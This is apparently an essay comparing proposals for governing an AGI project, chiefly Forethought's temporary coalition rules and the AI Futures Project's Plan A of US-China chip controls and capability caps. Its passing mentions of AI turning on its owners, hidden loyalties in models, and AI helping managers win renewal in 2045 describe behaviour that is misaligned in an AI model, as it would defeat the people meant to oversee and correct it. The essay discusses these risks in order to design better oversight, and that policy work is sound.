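Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that whoever first builds AGI will soon have enough power to govern the world. In that case, the project's founding rules would in effect become a world constitution, even if the founders did not intend it. Forethought therefore suggests that a coalition of democracies run the project under explicitly temporary rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted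 so that small countries did not dominate. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and assurances that the project would not threaten their sovereignty.

The main reason for temporary rules is that nobody knows how to govern a world with AGI, and people may do better once they have AI to help them. Forethought presents this as unfinished work and claims only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive, not that they are best overall.

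Forethought's model for the end date is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. In 1964 its founders signed temporary agreements that gave the American member 61 per cent of the votes, and aimed to have permanent ones by 1970. The negotiations ran late, and the permanent agreements took effect only in 1973. They reduced American control, so the deadline did eventually work, but until then the old rules stayed in force, which suited the United States. The three-year delay mattered little for satellites, but a similar delay could matter a great deal if a project already had decisive AI.

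The founders of an AGI project would have to decide what happens if talks on new rules fail. If the old rules stayed in force, the strongest member would have reason to stall. If the project shut down, any member that disliked it could end it by blocking an agreement. In the baseline case, the founders would also have to decide when the rules' term begins. Ten-year rules adopted in 2027 would expire in 2037, before anyone knew what decisive AI would look like, so it might be better to start the ten years when AI reaches a stated level of ability.

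A purely American project could use a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, had one. The government secretly used the section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress renewed it several times, though few members understood how it was being used. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, critics used the next expiry date, in 2015, to get Congress to end the bulk collection. A sunset clause on a secret AGI project would similarly do little good unless members of Congress knew what they were renewing.

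### Plan A: choosing 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It tells a year-by-year story in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not stepped in. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the Plan A story, a newly alarmed US president proposes joint regulation to China around 2029. China accepts because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing, explains how two governments that distrust each other could make this work. They would jointly control new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the power use of large data centres, then move them to licensed sites that each side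 could inspect. *Plan A* estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of the chips. The monitoring devices do not exist yet but might take only a year or two to develop.

Private companies in several countries would still build and sell AI. From the early 2030s, the two governments would gradually raise a shared limit on AI abilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on making stronger systems safe. If that work succeeded, the governments would give trusted AIs control of nuclear weapons around 2040, so that no human could launch them in a coup, and then allow superintelligence. Otherwise, the pause would continue.

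This path would be slow only by comparison. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. The government would support everyone else with a dividend.

Companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026). Outsiders could then check how companies trained their models and look for hidden loyalties, and smaller companies could catch up. But secret projects would learn from the published work too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives rough estimates for three levels of openness.

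| Rule for AI research | Safety-relevant information the public gets | Progress that leaks to secret projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish all training methods | 90% | 38% |
| Let isolated auditors release agreed reports | 40% | 24% |
| Isolate auditors almost completely | 0% | 7% |

These are one person's guesses, but they show the plan's tradeoff, which is to let more than a third of progress leak rather than leave the public unable to judge whether AI is safe. The plan can tolerate leaks more easily than a national project could, because most of its progress comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count, and regulators hold back new methods.

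80,000 Hours reports that the authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts their individual estimates at 3 to 15 per cent. The authors may have changed their minds, since Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo had already revised his figure. He sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, but he considers the alternatives worse.

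### Would the deal survive elections?

A deal signed in 2029 would have to outlast at least two American presidential elections before 2040. The authors estimate about a 48 per cent chance that it would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years, or roughly 6 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have about an even chance of lasting until 2040 and a 35 per cent chance of lasting until 2045.

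Astral Codex Ten cites two precedents. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was in force for barely two years, and it is the more worrying case here because an American election ended it. President Obama never sent it to the Senate as a treaty, so President Trump could leave without asking Congress.

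Plan A relies mainly on making the deal damaging to leave. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them, and both would return to something like the computing power they had at the start. A president who quit would therefore give up much of the country's AI. Kokotajlo also argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Americans would have more reason to keep this deal than a nuclear treaty, because superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, might turn on its owners or help a president become a dictator.

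Friedman thinks the plan wrongly assumes that two countries facing the same danger would keep a bargain. Washington might reject terms that let China catch up, and Beijing might reject terms that preserved an American lead. The president in the story also moves private companies' computers and binds the country for a decade, although Congress controls the money, courts protect property and a treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman adds that because the data centres are exposed, a false alarm could tempt one side to strike first. He would begin with narrow promises, limited inspections and American laws that could survive a change of leader.

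*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain and threaten until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would give the other so much power over its economy on those terms. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better idea, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. That is a fair defence of the goal, but it does not explain why the next president would accept a bargain that the last one made by telephone.

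The critic also fears that the inspection equipment would let governments read almost everything people did with AI. The author answered that surveillance would be worse under most other plans, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI. The author added that Plan A could allow more private use. A government elected on a promise of order could still repeal the privacy rules and keep the equipment.

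Readers raised other political problems. One asked the AI Futures Project why no government in the story takes over the AI companies, since a candidate who offered the simplest answer to public anger might win. Another, commenting on the project's *AI 2040*, imagined an American regulator whose 200 staff spend months on a subtle Indian breakthrough while the president deals with a war and a dispute about fish. Other companies copy the breakthrough before anyone acts. This reader would dismantle the chip industry instead, so that if the deal broke down, the world would still be 10 to 20 years from advanced AI. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then be more dangerous.

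AI Futures Project concedes much of the political criticism. Its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists American domestic government among the subjects the group is least sure about. The paper asks for a better way to design a regulator that companies could not capture, and for research on how often past agreements failed. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. That would give the deal a basis in American law, which a new president could not cancel alone.

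### Comparing the designs

| Design | Funding | Private research | Secrecy | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected long programme | Several years at a time, though Congress can still cut it | Competes with companies from the start | Many sites to guard | Contractors and staff have years to gain influence |
| Standby organisation | $5 billion a year until the trigger | Little effect before the sprint | Few decisive secrets before the sprint | President and Congress must both approve the sprint |
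| Bostrom's global company | Investors, who may leave | Continues, but a favoured company could absorb rivals | Foreign owners and sites add risk | Shareholders and regulators |
| Chessen and Martell's programme | Federal money, with no amount stated | Supports neglected work | Mostly open | Civilian officials, under each president |
| Forethought's interim project | Several governments | Depends on the coalition's rules | More governments share the secrets | Fixed votes until renegotiation |
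| Plan A | Mostly companies | Continues below a shared limit | Open methods, secret weights | National regulators, with disputes settled between leaders |

The standby organisation has the fewest serious weaknesses for a wait that lasts until 2045 and whose cause is unknown. It needs little public money before the sprint, leaves companies alone for a long time and has little worth stealing in its early years. Its weak point is the start of the sprint, when a small agency would suddenly become one of the most powerful in the government. Forethought's temporary rules could help, because Congress could write them in advance and have them take effect at the trigger. If the forecasts of early arrival are right, a standby organisation might never get the years it was designed for, and something like Plan A would be the main way to make the wait last until 2045. The two are compatible, since an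 American standby organisation could develop the inspection equipment that such a deal would need.

### Protection from elections is also protection from correction

A rule that stops a reckless president from wrecking a good project also stops a sensible president from fixing a bad one. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia would discourage a president from leaving the deal on a whim, but voters who had good reason to leave would face the same penalty. Bostrom's foreign keys would protect a company from seizure even if its managers had become dangerous, although Washington could still regulate it. One reader of Plan A noticed a similar problem with openness, since no later government can make companies' methods secret again once they have been published.

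Holding votes less often protects a sound project but lets a failing one run longer. Suppose each vote in Congress has a 5 per cent chance of ending a sound project by mistake. Over eighteen years, the project has a 40 per cent chance of surviving if votes are annual and an 86 per cent chance if they are held every six years. But if the project goes wrong at some random moment, Congress will wait three years on average for its next chance to stop it under the six-year schedule, instead of six months under the annual one. For a sprint costing $100 billion a year, the longer wait raises bad spending from about $50 billion to $300 billion. For a standby organisation costing $5 billion a year, it raises bad spending from $2.5 billion to $15 billion, which is a much more reasonable price for stability.

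Congress could also protect some parts of a project more than others. Auditors, safety researchers and testers need steady funding, because a president or contractor who disliked their findings would otherwise cut it. The choice of technical method and the largest contracts need much less protection. A project set up this way could lose its data centres in a bad year and still have people who can judge the next plan. Protected auditors can still be captured, so outsiders would need to check some of their work.

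Elections will not always correct mistakes. In the last years before 2045, a newly elected president could try to misuse the project, and a rule that let the president change everything at once would make that easier. Giving the project's managers more independence would only shift the risk of misuse to them. It would be safer to require several people who answer to different institutions to approve any use of the most powerful models, as Davidson and colleagues suggest.

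If Congress voted every six years on whether to renew a project founded in 2027, the third vote would fall in 2045, when the project's managers might already have AI good enough to help them win renewal. Congress could hold that vote in 2042 instead, after independent scientists had tested the models and published their findings.
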